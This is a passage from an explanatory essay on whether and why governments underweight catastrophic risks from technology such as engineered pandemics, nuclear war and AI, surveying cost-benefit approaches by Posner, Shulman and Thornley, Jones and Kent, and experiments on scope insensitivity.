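# Why decision makers underweight civilisational risk from technology, and how to put it on the agenda

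## The claim that catastrophic technological risk is neglected

Civilisational risk is the chance of an event that destroys civilisation or does it severe and lasting damage. The event may be natural, such as a large asteroid impact, or it may come from technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or artificial intelligence. Scientists have warned of technological catastrophe since at least 1945, when veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Many who issue such warnings also argue that people and governments give the danger far less attention than it deserves. This argument is hard to test, partly because it combines several claims about what people know, believe and do.

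### Three kinds of risk

Global catastrophic risk, a narrower term than civilisational risk, is the chance of very great harm worldwide, though scholars have not agreed on how great. In the research review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes that Bostrom and Cirkovic proposed a threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), while the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed somewhere between 17 million and 100 million people, which meets the first threshold but falls well short of the second.

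In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Torres, 2015, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*). This definition is hard to apply to a loss that looks permanent but isn't, such as a world tyranny that humanity escapes centuries later. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research group at Oxford, therefore suggested defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under that definition, a tyranny with very poor odds of escape would count even if humanity later escaped. In a 2022 law, the United States Congress defined existential risk more simply, as human extinction alone, and global catastrophic risk as events that could significantly harm or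 set back civilisation at the global scale (U.S. Code, *Title 6—Domestic Security*).

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would probably be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Smoke from burning cities could dim the sun for years and ruin harvests. One team of modellers, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, estimates that over two billion people could die, about a quarter of humanity, though another team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. Even with two billion dead, the war would count as existential only if the roughly six billion survivors and their descendants never recovered.

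### Why technological risks are harder to estimate

Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometre, and the chance that one of that size will strike in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. The frequency of supervolcanic eruptions is much less certain. Estimates for one on the scale of Toba, which erupted 74,000 years ago, range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million years. A cruder estimate for all natural hazards together relies on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, since it probably would not have lasted so long if the yearly chance of natural extinction were high. From that record, one group of researchers derived an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for extinction by natural causes. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who collects these figures, also cites a critic's caution that past natural hazards did not strike a civilisation with modern fragilities.

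These methods do not work for technological risks. No engineered pandemic has ever killed a tenth of humanity, so there is no past frequency to measure, and the genus *Homo* had no laboratories for almost all of its history. The risk also changes over time, because each advance in biology can lower the money and skill a small group would need to make a dangerous agent. Whether anyone makes one depends on human choices, which geological records do not capture. Experts' estimates therefore differ widely. One pair of researchers judged the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", while the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. Many leading artificial intelligence researchers have signed a statement that treats extinction from AI as a risk to reduce, while many others think that outcome highly unlikely.

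A critic who claims that governments neglect asteroids can compare their spending with a fairly solid estimate of the risk. Experts disagree about the risk from engineered pathogens, so a critic who claims that governments neglect it must first take a side in that dispute.

### Rees's charge of denial

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, gave the complaint its best-known form while he was helping to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. In an editorial of 8 March 2013, which CSER posted as *Denial of Catastrophic Risks*, he argued that people in rich countries "fret too much" about minor hazards, such as improbable air crashes, possible carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, and should worry more about events that have never happened but would devastate the world if they happened even once. An op-ed published the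 same week in The Japan Times, *Blithe as can be about the risks to everything* (2013), makes the same charge in almost the same terms, and its text includes the words "in denial". Rees had earlier applied the charge to the Cold War in his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, where he wrote that most people, in his view, ignored the chance that the superpowers would stumble into a nuclear exchange. A year after the editorial, in *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, an interview for the World Economic Forum, he directed it at institutions, naming governments and corporations.

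Rees often adds that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable. In *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity this century?* (2021), he credited this maxim to the forecaster Nate Silver, but the idea is older. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces a passage from the foreword that Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, wrote for Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. Schelling explains that a contingency planners have not seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it. This reasoning is circular, and it involves no evidence about the probability. The attack on Pearl Harbor did look like a long shot, but so did war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war the attack was hardly reckless.

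The maxim counters the inference that an event is improbable because it is unfamiliar, but it gives no reason to think that any particular unfamiliar event is likely. Many unfamiliar scenarios are improbable. Rees accepts this. He told the World Economic Forum that some scenarios belong to science fiction and that he wanted the Cambridge centre to separate them from the rest.

### Price's taxi

Six weeks before the editorial, Huw Price, a philosopher and another of the centre's founders, had published his own account in an essay for the *New York Times*. *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013) begins in a taxi that he shared in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident related to artificial intelligence as of heart disease or cancer. Price knew the idea that machines might one day improve themselves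 beyond human control, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone with a solid career in software.

Price did not adopt Tallinn's number, because he had seen no strong case for that much pessimism, and he reports that Tallinn is not always so gloomy. He argues more modestly that human intelligence, which accounts for the success of the species, is the product of biological constraints, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a body can spare. Technology will probably overcome these constraints, and Price sees no compelling grounds for confidence that people would come through the change in reasonable shape. Without such grounds, he concludes, "we have cause for concern". A sceptic can reply that a lack of reassurance is weak evidence of danger. The argument also includes no estimate of how large the danger is, so it cannot show how much anyone neglects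 it.

In the essay, Tallinn compares worrying about catastrophe to wearing a seat belt, which is sensible even though an accident is unlikely and the belt might not help and occasionally does harm. Price adds that many people who accept this still leave the belt off in a taxi, perhaps out of optimism, because caution isn't cool, or for fear of hurting the driver's feelings. He suggests that worrying about catastrophe may have similar "image problems".

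This conjecture rests on an anecdote, and there are reasons to doubt it. *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2018), a paper on obstacles to thinking about global catastrophe, divides such risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. It counts many of the supposedly existential dangers as sexy and gives overpopulation as an example of an unsexy risk. Rees himself complained that the media were full of end-of-the-world films. People may find catastrophe a glamorous subject and only the precautions dull.

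### Four claims inside one charge

Rees describes people who deny the risk, and Price describes people who don't wear a seat belt. These are different failings, and both differ from never having heard of the risk. The charge of neglect covers at least four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

People may not have heard of the risk, which interviews and surveys can find out. They may have heard of it but judge it too unlikely, which a researcher can show only by comparing their probabilities with better ones. They may get the probability about right but care too little about the size of the harm, in which case experimenters who change only the number of deaths in a scenario should see hardly any change in the response. Or they may accept the risk, grasp its size and still not act, which shows up in votes, budgets and laws but may not show up in interviews. Rees moved between several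 of these explanations in a single interview. He spoke of getting risks "on the radar", of politicians who put short-term and local concerns first, and of how hard it is to persuade anyone to pay for protection against something that will probably not happen, which he compared to the temptation to skip the premium on one's house insurance.

Ines Moreau, an invented official, manages the biosecurity budget of a mid-sized country. She has received a proposal to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus by post, but she has not funded it.

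Perhaps she does not know that anyone could try such a thing. A two-page briefing may then be enough.

A decision maker may have read the briefing years ago and put the chance of a disastrous pandemic at one in a million per decade, while her scientific advisers put it at one in a thousand. A vivid account of how terrible the pandemic would be does not address her doubt that it will happen. She needs to know who produced the higher figure, by what method, and how often the same people have been right before. Her advisers could also be wrong, in which case she has no error to correct.

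Suppose an official accepts that there is a one in a thousand chance of a pandemic that would kill a hundred million people. She still gives a proposal to guard against it the same priority as a measure against an equally likely local outbreak that would kill ten thousand. The expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, is 100,000 deaths for the pandemic and 10 for the outbreak. Seeing the two figures side by side might change her mind, as might a budget rule that requires her office to calculate the expected loss for every proposal.

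Or Moreau accepts every point and wants to sign, but her minister faces an election next year. The companies will complain at once, the money comes out of this year's budget, and most of the people she would protect live abroad or are not yet born. The economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh describes these incentives in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He points out that future people cannot vote or bargain, and that each government gains if it can leave others to pay. More facts about viruses would not help Moreau here, but a legal duty to screen might, or a protected fund, or a treaty under which neighbouring countries pay their share.

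A campaigner who picks the wrong version of Moreau can appear to succeed, because after a good briefing Moreau may know more and worry more but still spend nothing.

Rees blamed the poor preparation for Covid-19 on politicians and a public who look only to the local and the short term and ignore the maxim about unfamiliar events. But health ministries were familiar with pandemics. Leigh's lecture lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as earlier warnings, yet many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. Ignorance of the hazard explains little of that. Doubt about its likelihood, or incentives to put off the expense, could explain more, but unpreparedness alone is not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

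### The intellectual agenda and the policy agenda

Claims of neglect also differ in who is said to be neglecting the risk. A risk can be on just one of two agendas: the intellectual agenda, which is the set of problems that scholars treat as deserving serious work, or the policy agenda, which is the set that officials treat that way.

Rees asked in 2013 for more serious study of catastrophic risks, and that part of his complaint is now dated. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,437 documents and sorted them into ten research clusters. Coverage is still uneven, however. In May 2026, Leigh told an audience of economists that their discipline had largely overlooked human extinction.

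The American law of 2022 orders the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by the policy institute RAND, has since covered six such risks, with estimates of likelihood "where feasible". The law puts the subject on the policy agenda, but only weakly, since a duty to report every ten years obliges nobody to spend anything between reports. Rees has also worried that the subject will reach the agenda too late, and wrote in the online magazine Edge that he feared desperate efforts to cope with such risks might dominate politics by 2050.

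### Underweight by what standard

A risk is underweighted if it gets less attention or money than it deserves by some stated standard, but people who claim this often don't state one. Rees hinted at a standard when he told Scientific American, in *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, that cutting the probability of catastrophe by one part in a million would justify the Cambridge centre's existence. If the catastrophe is extinction, that cut would avert 8,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, without counting future generations. Leigh appeals to consistency, borrowing an argument from the economist Charles Jones that if it made sense to spend about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, significant spending against extinction is not fanciful. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) compares the public's concern with that of experts.

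These yardsticks can disagree. How much weight to give a small chance of catastrophe is a separate theoretical problem, in which the value of people not yet born may outweigh every other consideration. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, urges scholars to state the moral and empirical assumptions behind their risk analyses. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who calls a government negligent.

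A second difficulty with the charge is that people do not always ignore small probabilities. Rees himself thinks people worry too much about air crashes, which are rare. Sometimes people react to how bad an outcome is and ignore how unlikely it is, which psychologists call probability neglect. Wiener offers a way to reconcile this with the neglect of catastrophic risk. He argues that the public worries more than experts do about dangers people have experienced and can easily picture, but less than experts do about rare catastrophes nobody has lived through. He also warns that hasty precaution against one catastrophe can set the wrong priorities and may raise the risk of another.

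Asteroids don't fit Rees's pattern well. No living person has seen a large impact, yet he told Scientific American that some people worry about asteroids too much, given how well astronomers understand the hazard. In the same answer he backed a project to look for dangerous asteroids, because it will soon be possible to deflect them. These views are compatible, because how much people worry about a risk is separate from how much they do about it.

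## Theory: how much weight a small chance of catastrophe deserves

Governments already have a standard for how much to spend on reducing small risks of death, and they use it mostly for roads, pollution and medicines. This standard, the value of a statistical life, is the sum a government will spend on safety to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate it from what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current US figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year.

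The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) puts the population at 341.8 million. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that kills every American therefore amounts to 341,800 expected deaths. At $14.2 million per death, the expected loss is about $4.85 trillion.

A policy's benefit is only the reduction in risk it achieves, so an expected loss of $4.85 trillion doesn't by itself justify spending that much. A programme that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 prevents 34,180 expected deaths, which makes it worth about $485 billion. If the 1-in-1,000 chance is spread over a century, a year's spending should be compared with one year's share of the expected loss, about $48.5 billion.

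The multiplication also fails for large risks. It gives a value of $4.85 quadrillion for all American lives, more than Americans could pay. The total can be this high because the $14.2 million per life comes from choices about small risks, in which nobody has to pay the whole sum to stay alive.

### Posner's price on catastrophe

Richard Posner, a federal judge and law professor at Chicago, brought this method to the subject in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Parson (2007) reviewed the book for economists in *The Big One* and described its subject as four risks that could, at worst, end advanced civilisation or do even greater harm: asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, abrupt global warming and bioterrorism.

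Posner's treatment of bioterrorism shows how the method can work without an agreed probability. In a talk on the book, reported in Reason magazine, he considered an attack that kills 100 million Americans. He valued the deaths at $7 million each, or $700 trillion, and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total loss of $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Dividing the spending by the loss shows that the research is good value if it cuts the yearly chance of the attack by at least 1 in 500,000. The allowance for suffering looks arbitrary, but without it the threshold only rises to 1 in 350,000. An official who has no idea how likely an attack is may still have a view on whether the research reduces the chance by that much.

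Posner's figure for human extinction is odder. A hostile review in Mises Daily (2006) gives it as $600 trillion, or $100,000 for each of the six billion people then living. That total is less than the cost of the attack on America alone. He had adjusted the American value of life before applying it to the whole world. Hemel reports in *The End of the World As We Know It* that Posner assumed a 1-in-10-million chance each year of disaster from the accelerator. These figures imply an expected loss of $60 million a year, which would be well over a hundred times larger with the full American value of life.

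Posner blames politicians' short horizons for some of the neglect, but his method doesn't favour every precaution. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) argues that better warnings and emergency systems would have saved many victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami at a reasonable cost. Moving people away from the coasts would have saved more, but outside the most vulnerable or least valuable areas it would probably cost more than it is worth, because a country would bear the cost every year and large tsunamis are rare.

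### A package for the United States

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley apply the standard method to a list of actual measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they take their starting probabilities from Toby Ord, whose estimates for the coming century are 10% for artificial intelligence, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least 17% for the century, or about 1.85% for a decade if the danger is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

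Shulman and Thornley's list includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They then value those lives using assumptions unfavourable to their case. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range in 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, discounted at 7% a year, the highest rate in official use, the benefit is still worth $646 billion.

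With their preferred assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk matters more to this result than any of Ord's probabilities. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure with a thought experiment about a vast collection of possible worlds that fit the evidence about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. They think this is a low bar, and perhaps it is, but it is still a judgement, and they admit that a full defence would need more room. On the cautious assumptions, the package is worth its cost only if the true reduction is at least about 0.06 points. With their preferred value of life and discount rate, the threshold is about 0.025 points.

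Of the roughly $320 billion itemised in the budget, about $300 billion goes to biological threats and at most $10 billion to AI, even though AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures. Someone sceptical about AI risk could therefore remove the AI spending and reduce the total by no more than about 3%.

### Jones's model of spending on AI

Charles Jones, whose comparison with Covid-19 Leigh borrowed, arrives at far larger sums. Covid carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, uses the comparison to motivate a model, but admits that the analogy is limited and that nobody knows whether the 4% of GDP given up for Covid was the right amount.

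In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. There is a single risk of extinction, which strikes or fails to strike at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending on safety improves the odds of enjoying the rest of one's life, but it leaves less to consume now. At the best division, the last dollar does equal good in either use, and this condition can be written as

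s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts in figures that he regards as low: 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, since $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product is 0.018, so safety should get about 1.8% of GDP.

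In the full model, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% a year.

Jones puts American GDP at about $85,000 a head, so 15.8% of GDP is around $4.6 trillion a year. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year. Both calculations use ordinary values of a statistical life, but their results differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mainly because they model the effect of spending differently. Shulman and Thornley price particular measures, while Jones assumes that more spending always reduces risk further, along a smooth curve whose shape he chose rather than measured. It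 is an open question whether researchers could use even a tenth of $4.6 trillion a year to reduce risk.

Jones deals with this by running ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP, and it is at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in a third of them it is zero, because the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. This doesn't require extreme values. The best amount falls to zero if spending is a fifth as effective as in his main case, or if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

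### Kent and the collider

The accelerator in Posner's book was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, in New York State. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists used evidence from nature to limit the estimated risk. Busza and colleagues relied on the Moon, which has survived 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. They derived several upper limits on the chance of catastrophe, the weakest of them 1 in 100,000. Dar and colleagues relied on the fact that stars aren't turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. Their main upper limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life.

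In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent multiplied these limits by the six billion people then alive. Dar's limit allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Busza's weakest allows up to 60,000. Kent stresses that these are upper limits. The observations are consistent with zero risk, and theory suggests that the risk is zero. But the physicists had claimed that the limits were reassuring by themselves, and Kent thinks a limit is reassuring by itself only if people would go ahead knowing that the risk was exactly that high. He argues that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 bystanders.

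Some of the original reassurances contained plain mistakes. Dar's group wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But at a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade, the expected number of catastrophes over those 50 million decades is one. Busza's group at first described a risk limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and removed the remark after Kent objected.

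Kent also calculates a limit that would match existing policy. British guidance on nuclear waste set a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in a million per year for an accident that might kill about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger than five, so a consistent limit for the risk of killing everyone would be about 1 in a million billion per year, or 10⁻¹⁵.

This is much stricter than cost-benefit analysis. At today's American value of life, 120 expected deaths cost about $1.7 billion, less than the $2 billion Congress paid for the collider. An economist who thought the physics valuable enough could accept that risk, but Kent could not, at least without a public argument, because the people exposed had not agreed to it and the authorities had told them it was negligible. He grants that benefits can sometimes justify a risk, but says Brookhaven never made that case.

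### Price's low bar

Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, restates Kent's point as the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

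Taken literally, the principle is very demanding. If 1 in 100,000 is the right target for a crew of seven, the target that gives the same number of expected deaths for eight billion people is about 1 in 100 trillion. Price suggests a looser standard for AI. He offers commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone on Earth still amounts to 800 expected deaths.

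In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Price objects that wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly studying it, so anyone who wants to set it aside needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to look into it. He accepts that some of the sceptics are leading experts, and he does not say they are wrong about AI. His argument supports investigating a risk but doesn't show how much to spend on it afterwards. It also seems to favour whoever claims the biggest disaster, because it requires less evidence as the claimed disaster grows.

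### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and says he will use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people unless you hand it over. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. However small a probability you give his threat, he can name a number of victims large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If expected loss is the right standard, it seems that the wildest claims should determine how every budget is spent.

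Price answers that expert advice can screen out absurd threats, and that the probabilities AI researchers discuss are far from tiny. This is a good answer for AI and pandemics, but it helps less with the collider, where the experts' own upper limits on the probability of catastrophe were small and the harm would have been total.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already contains a better protection, because it counts a limited number of people. At the official rate of $14.2 million per life, all Americans together are worth $4.85 quadrillion, so removing a 1-in-a-trillion chance of killing them all is worth $4,850. A more extreme threat to the same people, at the same probability, would not raise that figure. The figure is far higher if future people count equally. In a calculation he calls crude, Kent supposes that ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years,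 which makes 10¹⁷ lives. At the same rate per life, removing a 1-in-a-trillion chance of losing them all would be worth $1.4 trillion.

Someone who does want to count those lives might decide to ignore every probability below, say, 1 in a billion. But a danger of 1 in a million over a decade comes to about 1 in 3.7 billion per day, so anyone who assessed it daily would ignore it. Nobody has found a cut-off that avoids this problem and isn't arbitrary.

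### When nobody knows the probabilities

A more practical objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Evidence is needed to judge how reliable the published estimates are, but a government has to make a decision even if they are poor. Price points out that doing nothing is also a choice, and that NASA also had no large trials of seals at freezing temperatures to consult when it decided to launch Challenger.

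Analysts can also use methods that need less information, such as Posner's division of spending by loss. Shulman and Thornley offer another for pandemics. Economists have put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The world has seen about one pandemic of that severity per century, a yearly chance of about 1%, which means that a cut of this size would prevent about one in five. The pandemic measures in Shulman and Thornley's package cost less than $32 billion a year, so they pay for themselves if they prevent that many. This argument doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of something unprecedented, but no similar argument is available for AI.

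Some agencies respond to uncertainty by leaving out the estimate. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain (ABC News, 2026). Its administrator said it would still consider lives saved, but benefits without a dollar value are easy to overlook when the costs have one. If an agency considers the benefits of controlling even these familiar pollutants too uncertain to value, campaigners who hope to get engineered pathogens into the same kind of analysis have reason to worry.

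In work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman raised a deeper problem. Suppose that every time a disaster becomes ten times worse, it becomes only five times less likely. Each larger disaster then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. A distribution whose extremes become rare this slowly is said to have a fat tail. If a disaster ten times worse were instead twenty times less likely, each addition would be half the one before, and the total would stay finite. Weitzman argued that where we have little experience of extremes, our uncertainty about them has a fat tail, and that with a strong enough aversion to ruin the expected loss is infinite, in which case cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

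William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that this assumes a society willing to spend unlimited sums to avoid an infinitesimal chance of its own destruction. In his example, reported in Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, Weitzman's theorem implies that the world would pay $10 trillion to prevent a 1-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, but it spends perhaps $4 million a year on asteroids.

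Current spending is weak evidence here, because the question is whether people spend too little. But $10 trillion is still far too much by the usual standard. If each of the eight billion people now alive is valued at $14.2 million, removing a 1-in-100-billion chance of killing them all is worth about $1.1 million. The harm can't grow once everyone is dead, and that limit makes the expected loss finite. Weitzman's argument still holds for anyone who thinks the limit is enormously high or can't say what it is, because the answer then depends almost entirely on the limit they choose.

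### The costs of caution

The calculations so far have counted only the money spent on precaution, but precaution can also mean going without something good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that cost-benefit analysis can lead to different decisions from the precautionary principle, which calls for protection against harms that science cannot yet establish.

In his lecture slides, Jones (2025) supposes that AI would bring very fast growth but also a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asks how large a chance people should accept. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. On one standard assumption, people should accept a 33% chance. If extra consumption loses its value faster, they should accept 2% or less, because they gain little from being much richer. Jones gives the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which nobody needs. But if AI also cures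 cancer and heart disease and so halves mortality rates, even people who gain little from extra consumption should accept a chance of about 25%, because slowing AI down could leave them to die of those diseases.

Precaution may increase the danger. Shulman and Thornley propose nuclear measures but acknowledge that experts disagree about their effects. Jones cites a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell which suggests that a civilisation in a dangerous period might do better to grow faster and get through it sooner.

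Kent replies that caution often requires little sacrifice. Before running the collider at full power, Brookhaven could have paid for more theoretical work and some careful preliminary experiments, which he thinks would almost certainly have tightened the bounds on the risk a great deal. This would have delayed some interesting physics. He would rather wait until somebody identifies a worthwhile activity that strict risk limits make impossible than assume in advance that they would stop all progress. His argument is persuasive for a single laboratory but harder to apply to AI, where a delay could affect every patient the technology might help, and where Jones's numbers change from 2% to 25% depending on one assumption about medicine.

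### Many catastrophes and one budget

Suppose a country has thirty possible safety projects, each of which costs 2% of national income and has benefits worth 3%. Each passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but together they would cost 60% of national income, and people would be giving up heating long before the country had paid for all thirty.

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that judging such projects one at a time can give the wrong answer. The American Economic Association explains their argument with climate change and asteroids. If society removes the threat of climate change, deflecting an asteroid is as hard as before, but people face less background risk, so they are somewhat less willing to pay for asteroid defence, though it may still be worthwhile. Martin and Pindyck conclude that a government has to consider all the possible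 disasters together and pick the best set of projects, which is a much bigger task.

Safety measures can also overlap. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 1% risk from engineered pathogens, and two measures that would each halve it. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

These effects are serious when the sums are large. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.14% of GDP a year, too little to change how much people value their remaining income. But a government that spent Jones's 15.8% on AI risk alone would have to reconsider how much it could afford to spend on pandemics.

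Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction would be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion per year. Kent has little sympathy for this test, though he says many thoughtful people find it reasonable. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

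### What depends on future generations

Shulman and Thornley wrote their paper partly to separate the case for preventing catastrophes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. They calculate that about 80% of the American life-years their package saves would belong to people alive today. On their cautious assumptions, those life-years are worth $517 billion, which is more than the package costs. Jones gives future people no value when he calculates his 15.8%. If he counts one future population the size of the present one, the figure rises to 29.5%. Kent also leaves future people out of his limit of 10⁻¹⁵, and including his figure of 10¹⁷ future lives lowers it to 10⁻²².

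Shulman and Thornley think a government should not base its policy on the view that it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist. On that view, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice by the living. A government that accepted it might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky fields, build sealed colonies underground, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. Voters would not tolerate this for long. A government could instead give future people a good deal of weight without letting them outweigh everyone else, but someone would have to decide how much, and the usual sources of such figures, such as what people pay for bicycle helmets, cannot supply the answer.

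A refuge that lets a few thousand people survive a catastrophe and rebuild would save hardly any of those now alive, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would have governments spend on refuges only what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion a year.

How we judge Jones's 25% gamble on AI also depends on how much we value future generations. He reasons that each person dies either of cancer or of AI, so only the total risk of death matters. That is right if extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths. But cancer leaves survivors who can have children, and anyone who cares whether future generations exist will want the risk from AI to be much lower than 25%.

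## Experiments on how people judge rare and very large harms

People who judge a danger by its expected loss respond to both its probability and its size. Researchers can check whether people do this by giving different groups the same scenario with one number changed. If multiplying the deaths or the probability by ten hardly changes the answers, people must be judging by something else. Most of these experiments concern birds, small sums of money or ordinary government programmes, and only a few concern the end of humanity.

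### Birds in oil ponds

In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked about 1,200 shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so the offer rose by a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. This is the standard example of scope insensitivity, the tendency to value preventing a harm almost without regard to its size.

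People say they would pay little more to save many birds from oil than to save a few. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained that they imagine a scene, perhaps one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and base the amount mainly on that. Toby Ord has applied the idea to nuclear war. He thinks people treat any nuclear war as an utter disaster, and so fail to distinguish one that kills millions from one that kills a thousand times as many.

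Many economists rejected this reading of the bird study, and both sides had a stake in the dispute. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, surveys of this kind, which economists call contingent valuation, became a way to claim damages for wildlife that nobody buys or sells. Exxon sponsored research critical of the method, and Desvousges testified for oil and chemical companies. Richard Carson, one of the method's main defenders, had worked on the State of Alaska's survey of the spill.

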